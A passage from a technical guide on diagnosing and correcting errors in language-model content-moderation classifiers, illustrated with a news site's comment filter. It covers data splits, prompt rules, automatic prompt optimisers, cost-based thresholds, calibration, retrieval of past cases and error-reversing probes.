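| The policy is unclear | Two policy experts decide separately and name the clause they used | Rewrite the rule and relabel the affected items |
| The input lacks context | Reviewers label from the classifier's input alone, then with the full conversation | Add the missing context to the input |
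| The prompt omits a convention | Compare the recorded reasons with the prompt, add one sentence and rerun the group | State the convention in the prompt |
| The threshold is wrong | Sort right and wrong decisions by score and look for a better dividing line | Move the threshold |
| The model can't draw the distinction | Run the same prompt on a stronger model | Add examples, train the model or replace it |

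One group of errors can need two remedies. Of the 100 flagged comments that contain the same insult, 38 are acceptable. If new reviewers confirm the labels and experts agree that readers may quote the insult to object to it, the labels and the policy are sound. Some of the 38 are short replies that make sense only beside the comment they answer. Reviewers who see the reply alone get these wrong too, so the classifier needs more context. In the others, the quotation is obvious, but the exception appears only in the reviewers' handbook and needs to be added to the prompt.

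If the prompt already contained the exception, the site would look at the scores. Suppose the 38 acceptable comments scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and almost all of the 62 violations scored above 0.8. A higher threshold would then separate the two groups, but the site would have to check how the change affected its other comments. If the two groups had similar scores, no threshold could separate them.

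Unstated conventions deserve particular attention because they seem to be common. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the classifiers and similar models from 24 research papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. On 34 test sets, Jev with only a prompt scored below the original method. The main cause was a convention that the label's name didn't convey on 18 of these, a very large set of labels on four, and overly coarse probabilities on one. The other 11 had other or unclear causes. One such convention was in a hate speech dataset, where annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150.

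The count of 18 depends partly on judgement. An AI model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, keeping 27 of the 34, which gives a kappa of 0.67. The researchers had also picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

They tested the explanation by adding sentences that stated the conventions to the original prompts. Scores rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Deleting the same sentences from their best prompts lowered scores by 1.3 points, a drop that could be chance. The complete optimised prompts, some of which also included labelled examples, raised scores by 14.4 points. Stating a convention is therefore an easy fix to try early, but it is unlikely to remove most of the errors by itself. The Bluesky study found a larger effect from a larger addition, which gave detailed rules on what each label covers and its exceptions.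 These rules roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%.

To check the last cause in the table, the site can try a stronger model with the same prompt. If the stronger model gets the group right, the current model is probably the limit. If it makes the same mistakes, the site should look again for a missing convention or a wrong label. Some distinctions are hard to convey in any prompt. In one of Šuppa and Kopčan's tasks, the model had to rank 737 computer attack techniques from only their names and descriptions. Across their test sets, Jev typically reached 87% of the original method's score when there were at most ten possible answers, and 61% when there were a hundred or more.

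Even when people agree that an error happened, they are often unsure why, and so are automated judges. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examined cases in which an AI agent relied on the wrong fact. Judges agreed reasonably well on whether a failure was of a given type, but their kappa for the mechanism behind it was between 0.00 and 0.09. A quick check is therefore better evidence of the cause than a reviewer's opinion.

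### Splitting the corrected examples before any fix

Before starting on a fix, the site should divide its corrected examples into three parts. It uses the training part to write rules, choose in-context examples or adjust weights, and the validation part to choose between versions of the fix. It keeps the test part for one final measurement. Each part should also contain decisions that reviewers confirmed as correct, so that the site can see whether a fix makes any of them wrong.

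The validation and test parts must be separate because the winning version's score is usually partly luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the site scores each on its own batch of 35 comments. The best of the ten will score about 90% on average, although it is no better than the others. With batches of 500, it would score about 83%. Cui and colleagues saw this with DSPy, a prompt-optimisation tool that compared candidates on batches of 35. Its scores on those batches were up to 14 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the test data.

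In their own experiments, they aimed for 200 examples for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing. A site with fewer than 500 reviewed comments can't match that, and a smaller test set gives a less precise estimate of accuracy. An accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way when measured on 100 comments, and by about 3.5 when measured on 500.

Near-duplicates have to stay in the same part. If people paste the same abusive comment 50 times with small changes, and 40 copies land in the training part and 10 in the test part, the classifier can get those 10 right by recognising text it saw in training. Those 10 results then don't measure how well it handles new abuse. The site should group similar comments first, then assign each group to one part at random. Later comments that resemble an existing group should go in the same part as that group.

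Automatic matching won't find every copy. Azamnouri and colleagues searched their 1,000 job adverts for exact copies, similar wording and similar meaning, with a 90% similarity threshold for the last two. Annotators still found 39 duplicates that the search had missed. A lower threshold would catch more duplicates but also produce some false matches, which do little harm here because the site only places the comments together and doesn't delete them.

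Reviewers settle the labels in all three parts, but the people who diagnose errors and write fixes should read only the training part. Otherwise they may write a rule to suit a comment that later appears in the test. Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge that they developed their method on eight tasks, including the test data. They then checked the finished method, without changing it, on five further test sets, which they chose by a fixed rule. If the news site has already looked at its test comments, it can similarly collect and label a new set.

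## Correcting the classifier through its prompt

An operator can change a prompt or undo the change in minutes, so it makes sense to try this first. It works only if the classifier reads its policy from the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* tested nine systems on reclaimed slurs, words that the targeted group has adopted for itself, and could steer only those whose prompts contained the policy.

### Fixing an error by hand

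Of the news site's 100 flagged comments with the same insult, 38 were acceptable, many because they quote the insult to object to it. The prompt leaves out this exception. Suppose the insult is "parasites" and the prompt is:

> Decide whether the comment is abusive. Abusive comments generally attack or demean people. Answer 1 if the comment is abusive and 0 if it is not.
>
> Comment: [text]

The editor first needs to know which words in the prompt led to the error. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the researchers asked each model after its decision for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy passages it had relied on. If the site's model cites "attack or demean people" for the quoted insults, the editor can start with the definition. A model's account of its own decision can be wrong, so the editor still needs to check whether that wording caused the error.

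The editor then makes up to three changes, rerunning the group of errors after each and stopping when the errors are gone.

The smallest change is to make the definition more precise. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they leave it unclear when a rule applies. The site's definition also doesn't specify whether a comment counts as an attack when it only quotes someone else's.

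The next change is to state the exception, with conditions that a model can check in the text. Content-safety experts wrote such exceptions for a test in *Case as Judge*. One covers posts that describe a specific individual, but only if the description is factual and doesn't generalise to a broader gender group. The prompt also needs to specify whether the rule or the exception takes precedence, because some comments will object to one insult and add another.

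If errors remain, the editor adds a contrasting pair of in-context examples, one on each side of the line. The two should be as alike as possible except for the feature that decides the label. The revised prompt, with all three changes, might be:

> Decide whether the comment is abusive. Answer 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.
>
> Definition: A comment is abusive if its writer uses a demeaning word, such as "parasites", for a person or group, or agrees with someone else who does.
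>
> Exception: A comment is not abusive if its writer repeats a demeaning word only to object to it. If the writer also insults someone in their own words, answer 1.
>
> Examples:
>
> "You call people on benefits 'parasites'? Shame on this newspaper." Answer: 0
>
> "My dad called people on benefits 'parasites', and he was right." Answer: 1
>
> Comment: [text]

Both examples put the insult in quotation marks. If only the acceptable one did, the model could treat quotation marks as a sign that a comment is acceptable, and people could then avoid the filter by adding them. Both examples should come from the training part of the site's corrected comments.

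The new prompt won't fix the short replies among the 38, which need more context in the input.

The site should judge the fix by counting how many labels changed and how many of those changes were right. The model's explanations are a poor guide. In *Policy Over Purpose*, adding explicit definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions. A model might start citing the new exception and still flag the same comments.

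### How automatic methods use errors

Editing the prompt by hand becomes slow when there are dozens of groups of errors. Automatic methods do some of this editing, and they differ in how much they use the errors.

The simplest method is to add labelled examples to the prompt without changing the instruction. In a tutorial from LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, a classifier labels issues on the software site GitHub, and a user changes one label from "bug" to "documentation". The program stores the correction and adds it to the prompt, and the model then labels a similar issue "documentation". Once there are too many corrections to fit in the prompt, the operator has to choose a fixed set or retrieve the most similar ones for each new input. Retrieval is a change to the system around the model.

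Cui and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a fixed set of 20 examples. They either picked the examples at random or grouped the training examples by meaning and picked a varied selection. Neither method takes into account which examples the classifier gets wrong.

Search methods try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. One is MIPROv2, part of the prompt-optimisation tool DSPy. According to DSPy's documentation, MIPROv2 first runs random training examples through the model and keeps those the model gets right as candidates for the prompt. A language model then writes several instructions, using these examples and a summary of the data. Finally, a statistical search tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of validation data, and regularly scores the most promising combination on the full validation set.

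The first step discards any example the model gets wrong, which is a drawback for an operator with a file of corrected examples. A corrected example can still enter the prompt, because MIPROv2 also draws some labelled examples without checking whether the model gets them right. Otherwise, errors affect the search only by lowering a prompt's score.

The search covers both instructions and examples because the value of each depends on the task. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced the original MIPRO in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). They found that good examples often brought the largest gains, but instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules, as most moderation policies do.

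*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that also uses the content of the errors. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and runs one of them on a small batch of training examples. A language model then reads the results and revises the prompt. If the revision beats the original on that batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the validation examples. To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA finds the prompts that did best on each validation example and favours those that did best on the most examples. A prompt with a lower average score can therefore still be chosen if it correctly classifies some comments that the others get wrong. GEPA can also use human explanations of each score, so the news site could supply its reviewers' reasons along with the correct labels.

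Cui and colleagues' own method, ERGO, which they published at Amazon in July 2026, relies most directly on diagnosis. It works as follows:

1. Start with a one-line prompt that lists the labels. Shuffle the training examples and divide them into batches of 20.
2. Classify the next batch with the current prompt.
3. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If all are right, move to the next batch.
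4. Give a language model the current prompt and both groups of answers. The model identifies which pairs of labels the classifier confuses and why, proposes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt, including its instruction, examples and rules.
5. Score the new prompt on the full validation set.
6. Return to step 2 with the new prompt. When the batches run out, keep the version with the highest validation score.

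Without the right answers in step 4, the model tends to write overly broad rules that also change correct decisions. Each rewrite starts from the latest prompt, even if that prompt scored worse than the one before, so a bad rule can persist for several rounds. The final selection can still go back to an earlier version.

One error led to a useful rule for TREC, the question set that counts organisations as "human beings". In one run, the third batch included the question "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?", and the classifier chose "entities". The language model concluded that the classifier was treating companies as things, and added a rule that questions asking for a company, organisation, band or team belong under "human beings". The rule corrected the classifier's answers to more than 25 test questions in total across the experiment's five runs.

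A labelled example of the same question would have been less informative, because it wouldn't show that bands and teams count too. With 20 varied examples in the prompt, the classifier got 89.9% of the "human beings" questions right, compared with 95.4% for ERGO. But ERGO was less accurate on three other types, by 1.0 point on numeric values, 3.4 points on locations and 4.4 points on abbreviations.

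### How much automatic methods improve a classifier

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 200 training examples per dataset, and five runs with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of test items each method classified correctly. ERGO starts from the one-line prompt, whose scores come from a related experiment with the same model.

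| Dataset (number of labels) | One-line prompt | Random examples | Varied examples | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, question types (6) | 71.9 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CLINC150, assistant requests (150) | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (2) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Ethos, hate speech (2) | 63.4 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
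| Yahoo Answers, topics (10) | 72.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 20Newsgroups, topics (20) | 67.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews (2) | 91.4 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| MASSIVE, assistant requests (60) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 80.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

The five methods averaged between 85.4% and 85.7%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Each method did best on at least one dataset. ERGO did best on three, including TREC and CLINC150, where a few rules covered many errors. Plain examples did best on 20Newsgroups and MASSIVE, which have many overlapping labels and widely scattered errors. Random examples did as well on average as carefully varied ones, and neither required any search.

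Almost all of the improvement over the one-line prompt came from TREC and Ethos. On the other six datasets, no method gained more than 0.9 points on average, and ERGO lost slightly. As with TREC, the Ethos annotators followed a rule that the one-line prompt left out. They labelled a comment as hate speech only if it targeted people for their identity, so general swearing didn't count. ERGO inferred most of this rule from nine mistakes in its first batch, and validation accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8%.

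*From Errors to Rules* recommends starting with 20 varied examples and using ERGO if the remaining errors share a distinction that a rule could express. On six more datasets, ERGO never came first. It lost where errors were scattered, as the researchers expected, but it also lost to plain examples on datasets of news articles and film reviews, where the three most common confusions made up 69% and 98% of the errors. The label names already conveyed those distinctions, so there was no hidden convention to find. Deciding whether to use ERGO therefore requires someone to read the errors as well as count them.

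*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested six automatic prompt-optimization methods with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each three times on four tasks. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain prompt. All six methods improved the average score on one task, HelpSteer2, which required the model to grade answers against a rubric and format the result as structured data. The model could do this but didn't by default, and the best method raised its score from 68.0 to 74.8. On the other three tasks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

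The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. In both, most tasks gained little, and the large gains came where the model could do what the task required but the plain prompt left that requirement out. The prompt lacked a format on HelpSteer2 and a labelling convention on TREC and Ethos. Cui and colleagues also found that many individual runs fail. DSPy failed to improve on its default instruction in 35% of runs, and ERGO beat the one-line prompt in only 61% of runs across several models.

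The tasks and the amount of data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used tasks with open-ended answers and gave each method 20 training questions, too few to rank similar prompts reliably. Cui and colleagues used tasks with fixed labels and usually had 100 validation examples for choosing between prompts. The size of the validation set may have mattered more than the amount of training data, since ERGO averaged 85.2% after one batch of 20 training examples and 85.5% after all ten batches.

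To predict whether optimisation is worthwhile, Zhang and colleagues suggest writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts and comparing the best with the plain prompt on 20 new questions. They would continue only if the best candidate scores more than 2 points higher. This threshold separated their one success from their three failures, but it doesn't suit a classifier. Each of a classifier's answers is either right or wrong, so each of the 20 questions counts for 5 points and one lucky answer would exceed the threshold. The news site would need at least a few hundred comments for this test, and it would learn more by checking whether its handbook contains rules that the prompt omits.

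Simple search also seems to do about as well as elaborate search on classification. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) removed the reinforcement learning from one optimiser, leaving a model that wrote prompts from random examples and a rule that kept the highest-scoring ones. On two groups of classification tasks, the simple version scored within 0.4 points of the full one and cost at most about a third as much to run. In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) likewise found almost no difference between two optimisers on the task of sorting software requirements into categories. Both did much better than standard prompts, though, so optimisation can still help the small models in that study (7 to 8 billion parameters).

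A strong model can also write the prompt for a cheaper one. Cui and colleagues had Sonnet write prompts for Haiku to classify with. Haiku averaged 82.9% with these prompts, 82.4% with prompts it wrote itself, and 74.1% with the one-line prompt.

### Correcting a prompt from workflow outcomes

The experiments so far used fixed datasets with mostly reliable labels. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that learns from messier data. Its classifier is an AI judge that passes or fails code changes written by an AI agent. Engineers accept or abandon each change, and AutoRefine uses these outcomes as labels, much as the news site might use moderators' decisions.

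Outcomes can be misleading, since engineers sometimes abandon good code they no longer need. AutoRefine therefore starts by giving another language model, the "teacher", everything the judge sees plus the outcome. The teacher either explains the outcome from that evidence or sets the example aside. AutoRefine then compares the judge's decisions with the labels of the remaining examples. For each disagreement, a language model reads the judge's reasoning and the teacher's explanation, then proposes edits to the judge's prompt. It must pair every new reason to fail a code change with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't become steadily stricter. AutoRefine also limits the prompt's length and uses a separate validation set to choose which version to keep.

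To test the teacher, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one set at random. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 accepted changes that they had relabelled "abandoned", but only 16 of the 73 changes that engineers had really abandoned. It missed most of the opposite errors, keeping 19 of the 22 abandoned changes relabelled "accepted". A news site that copied this design could remove more wrong labels of one kind than of the other, which would bias the corrected prompt.

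The examples that the teacher sets aside also help identify errors that no prompt can fix because the input lacks the necessary evidence. This happened in another test, where the judge had to assess code without seeing a correct version of it. The teacher couldn't explain 12 of the 13 failures, and human engineers who saw the same information missed nearly all the failures they reviewed.

Meta's team used AutoRefine to update a judge whose prompt they had tuned on code from an earlier version of the agent. They measured agreement with the engineers using Scott's pi, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. On 17 recent changes not used in the tuning, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 older changes, however, it fell from 0.50 with the previous prompt to −0.02 with the new one.

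These figures come from very few decisions. On the 17 recent changes, the new prompt got 13 right and the old one got 10. On the 16 older changes, the new prompt got 8 right and the old one got 12. The 95% interval for the gain on recent changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74, so the true improvement could be close to zero. A plausible explanation for the loss on older changes is that 12 of the 16 came from three kinds of work that had become rare in the recent data. If the agent returned to that work, the team might need the old prompt again. A news site that tuned its prompt during an election could have the same problem when its readers went back to discussing football.

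### Why prompt corrections fail

An optimised prompt can score much higher on its validation examples than on new ones. The gap was up to 14 points with DSPy, and Chen found even larger gaps on other kinds of task. On an instruction-following task, one prompt scored 96.7% on a small validation set and 51.5% on the test set, though a difference in difficulty between the two sets may explain some of the gap.

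More searching can make the problem worse. When Chen tripled the search budget on a set of maths problems, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell. The choice of validation examples also matters. On another set of maths problems, validating on the first 15 in the file produced a prompt that scored 46.0% on the test, while validating on a random 15 produced one that scored 55.3%. The news site should therefore choose its validation comments at random, score every candidate on all of them, and compare only a few candidates. With 100 validation comments, a prompt with a 2-point lead has classified only two more comments correctly.

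A rule can also cause errors on comments the classifier previously got right. Suppose the exception for quoted insults clears 24 of the 38 acceptable comments but also lets through 10 of the 62 violations. Total errors in the group fall from 38 to 24, and accuracy rises from 62% to 76%, but readers now see 10 abusive comments that the old prompt would have caught. Similarly, on Ethos, ERGO's rule that profanity alone isn't hate speech caused it to miss some gendered slurs.

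Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Jev-Guard* (2026) checks the actions of AI agents against a tree of policies. When its researchers added an extra level of categories to the tree without retraining the model, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. All the new errors were in cybersecurity, where correct answers fell from 40 to 22 out of 50. The site should compare the old and new prompts rule by rule and list every decision that changed from right to wrong.

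Prompts also grow as operators add rules, and long prompts tend to work worse. OpenAI says its model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 worked best. OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduced accuracy. In Chen's experiment on removing private information from requests, GEPA wrote a 6,074-character prompt with many special cases taken from the training data. It scored 90.1%, compared with 94.1% for a much shorter prompt built around one general rule. Zadenoori and colleagues found that longer prompts tended to score lower in requirements classification. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) linked redundant text to worse performance on step-by-step reasoning tasks. Neither finding proves that length caused the worse results, because optimisers may add more text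 when a task is going badly.

Some of the accumulated rules will contradict each other, and language models are not good at removing the bad ones. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers planted unhelpful rules in an AI agent's instructions, then showed a model one of the agent's failures and asked it to revise them. When the failure was of a kind that a planted rule affected, the model neutralised that rule in only 44% of cases. It never diagnosed a rule as wrong. For failures caused by a rule about rounding numbers, it usually said that the agent had applied the rule where it wasn't needed, and narrowed the rule. On the news site, revising rules this way would leave a bad rule in place with a growing list of exceptions. Before adding a rule, an editor should check whether deleting or rewriting an existing one would fix the error.

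Finally, a new prompt can change decisions through its wording alone. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, then reworded the prompt in three ways that kept its rules and thresholds. On 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the originals 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. The sample gave equal weight to each level of exposure, so it probably contained more borderline tasks than usual. Vague prompts may make the problem worse, but *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) notes that recent studies also found large effects with well-specified prompts, often from bigger changes in wording.

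The site can estimate this effect by rewording its old prompt without changing any rule and counting how many labels change. If the corrected prompt improves accuracy no more than a rewording does, the new rule may have contributed nothing. The site also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. When Zhang and colleagues switched from Haiku to Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods still helped on HelpSteer2, but four helped on another task, up from one.

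## Corrections made around the model: thresholds, past cases and correction layers

Every rule an editor adds makes the prompt longer and more likely to contain contradictions. An operator can instead leave the main instructions and the weights alone and change the parts around the model, the easiest of which is the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a comment has a probability p of breaking the rules. If the news site flags it, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each false positive costs c_FP. If the site lets it through, that decision is wrong with probability p, and each false negative costs c_FN. On average, flagging costs no more than letting the comment through when:

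(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Solving for p gives the rule:

flag the comment if p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the site doesn't have to measure how bad either error is on its own. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same formula, and *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) credits the proof to a 2001 paper by Elkan. The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

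The harm from a mistake can also depend on the kind of comment, in which case each kind gets its own threshold. If missing a threat of violence is 19 times as harmful as wrongly removing a comment, the threshold for threats is 0.05. The threshold for mild rudeness could stay at 0.5.

### Why the scores need calibration

The formula works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of comments scoring 0.2 break the rules, about 70% of those scoring 0.7 do, and so on. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank comments in the right order aren't enough.

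The news site's audit shows how much this matters. The site passed 5,000 comments that scored just below its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and these comments scored between 0.4 and 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, at least 2,000 of the comments would break the rules, but only 300 do, or 6%. An editor who trusted the scores and wanted a threshold of 0.2 might start by lowering it to 0.4, with these results:

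| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Violations missed | 400 | 100 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 980 | 5,680 |
| Precision | 62% | 25% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 4 and a wrongful flag 1 | 2,580 | 6,080 |

The total cost more than doubles. The change would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 16 times as much as a wrongful flag, because the site wrongly flags 4,700 more comments to catch 300 more violations. The best threshold may even be above 0.5, if comments that score just above 0.5 also break the rules less than 20% of the time.

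The site can calibrate its scores with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled comments:

calibrated p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b)), where s = ln(p / (1 − p))

After this step, a raw score of 0.45 would become roughly 0.06, and the site could use the threshold of 0.2 as intended. The site could instead skip calibration, add up the cost of the errors at each possible threshold on validation data, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

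Both methods need labels that represent all traffic. Appeals and reports, which reveal mostly false positives, would lead the site to set the threshold too high. A small random sample isn't much better, because 500 comments would include only about ten violations. The site can use its audit of comments near the threshold, provided it keeps the audit's weights.

### What a threshold can't repair

Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless the scores already separate right decisions from wrong ones. It also can't fix confident mistakes. After the site lowers its threshold to 0.4, it still misses 100 violations among the 92,420 comments that score below it. If those violations score no higher than the acceptable comments around them, lowering the threshold further would wrongly flag about 923 acceptable comments for each violation it caught. To find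 these violations, the site needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as past decisions on similar comments.

### Adding similar past cases to the prompt

When corrected examples no longer fit in the prompt, the operator can store them in a library and retrieve the most relevant ones for each input.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Meta. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The library stores labelled examples with their embeddings and short explanations. For each new input, the system finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones and puts all four in the prompt. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model then gives a probability that the input is unsafe. To correct an error, the operator adds an example with the right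 label, which takes effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining usually takes days to weeks.

The researchers trained the classifier on prompts for image generators. On similar test prompts, it ranked every unsafe prompt above every safe one, but so did a fine-tuned Llama without retrieval. The benefit of retrieval appeared on I2P++, a dataset unlike the training data. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was only 0.23 with the original library. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and another new dataset to the library, without retraining the model.

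A few hundred examples provided much of this benefit. The researchers also averaged the results over the original text and eight disguised versions, which had changes such as typos and extra punctuation. This average was 0.24 with no added examples, 0.50 with 212 and 0.68 with all 1,691. Retrieving more examples for each input also helped, but the gains had almost stopped by eight examples per input.

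However, I2P++ may be unusually easy for retrieval because its unsafe items are all image-generator prompts and its safe items are all captions of photographs. A retrieved example can therefore help by showing which collection a text resembles. The news site's hard cases are more alike, since the same insult appears in both acceptable and abusive comments.

Retrieved cases may also correct misses better than false positives. When Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations, 99.5% of the safe prompts that the model had classified correctly became "unsafe", but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts became "safe". The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's safety training. If the news site's model has had similar training, it may keep flagging quoted insults even when shown examples labelled acceptable. The site should therefore measure how well the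 library corrects each kind of error.

Google uses retrieval to deal with new kinds of forbidden ads. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add reasoning to the retrieved examples and report that the system can enforce against a new violation pattern within days.

A system can also retrieve passages of the policy instead of past cases. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested one built by their company, Contextual AI, on template sentences about different groups. When they removed a group from the policy's list of protected groups, the system correctly allowed almost all attacks on that group. But some removals also changed how well it detected attacks on other groups. Removing furries, a subculture whose members identify with animal characters, cut the detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 86%,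 and removing homeless people cut it to 85%. After any change to a stored policy, the site should also test the rules it didn't edit.

### Letting past cases decide the label

In the systems above, a language model still makes the decision and can disregard the examples. Qiao and colleagues copied one ad's decision to similar ads, which avoided further model calls. Researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, published *Case as Judge* in November 2026. Its system, CaseLaw, takes a vote among several past cases.

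CaseLaw first uses a model called NoteCap to convert a post into a structured summary that lists the phrases that might break a rule, the main claim, the topic and the style of expression. An embedding model turns the summary into numbers, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes. If no case votes, the post goes to a human reviewer.

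The thresholds let some cases apply more widely than others. A case with an obvious threat can vote on loosely similar posts, while a case that depends on sarcasm needs a much closer match. The researchers set each threshold by checking how it affected missed violations and false positives on validation data.

Moderators search the library by meaning and by keyword to find the cases that a policy change affects. The researchers first trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, so their term "training-free" describes only such updates. In a test on 2,000 posts, precision was 66 to 67% when the system embedded the original text and 86 to 88% when it embedded NoteCap's summaries.

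The main test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The researchers then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts. They measured precision and recall on 5,000 test posts, averaged over the four levels:

| Method | Precision / recall before the change | Precision / recall after the change |
|---|---|---|
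| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9% | 82.9 / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6% | 66.0 / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2 / 76.6% | 65.1 / 65.6% |

CaseLaw's library contained the revised labels. *Case as Judge* doesn't state whether the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on these labels or updated Class-RAG's library with them, but the results suggest they did neither. A model that was right on 77% of posts and never changed would still be right on about 77% of the 80% whose labels stayed the same, or 62% of all posts. On the other 20%, it would be right only where its old mistake matched the new label, which adds at most 5 percentage points. Its score should therefore be between 62% and 66%, and the fine-tuned model scored about 65%. The same calculation gives 63% to 67% for Class-RAG, which scored 66%. These ranges are rough because they assume that the old errors were equally common among posts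 whose labels changed and those whose labels didn't.

If the other methods kept the old labels, the test shows only that an updated system follows a new policy better than an outdated one, not that voting adapts better than retraining or than Class-RAG with an updated library. The results from before the change are a fairer comparison, because all three methods then had labels that matched the policy. CaseLaw led fine-tuning by about 7 points and Class-RAG by about 5. Its remaining advantage is that relabelling cases is quicker than retraining, although moderators still have to find and review the affected cases. With a fifth of the labels changing, that would be about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases.

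CaseLaw also needs a large and varied library. Its F1 score was 64% with 1,000 cases, compared with 84% with 40,000. F1 fell to 70% when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates, and to 69% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. With that imbalance, recall on the worst-performing label also dropped from 77% to 51%.

A library made only from the news site's complaints would have all these weaknesses. It would contain only 334 cases, and acceptable comments would outnumber violations by more than seven to one. The site would have to add confirmed violations and remove repeated comments before using the cases to vote. *Case as Judge* recommends adding a batch of past decisions only if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the decisions in a sample, to keep out wrong labels.

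### A learned layer that reverses likely errors

Another approach is to predict when the classifier is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) predicts errors from the classifier's internal state, the thousands of numbers the model computes just before it gives its verdict. These numbers can contain information that the verdict doesn't use, because the underlying language model learned about much more than safety.

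The researchers train two probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. One handles "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing a violation. The other handles "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something acceptable. For an internal state z, the probe for verdict y calculates:

probability that the verdict is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_y · z + b_y))

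Training fits the weights w_y and the constant b_y separately for each verdict, using examples labelled under the operator's policy. After calibration, the system reverses any verdict that is more likely to be wrong than right. In all 60 comparisons, two probes agreed with the policy labels more often than a single shared probe did.

The cost formula also applies to these estimates because they are calibrated. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the news site should reverse a "safe" verdict when its probability of being wrong is at least 0.2, and an "unsafe" verdict only when that probability is above 0.8.

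Sandoval and Topcu used 0.5 for both. They tested the method on three safety classifiers and two datasets of prompts and answers. In the table, agreement is the share of verdicts that match the policy labels, and over-blocking is the share of acceptable items that the system blocks.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement before → after | Missed unsafe items caught | Over-blocking before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
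| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9 → 8.0% |
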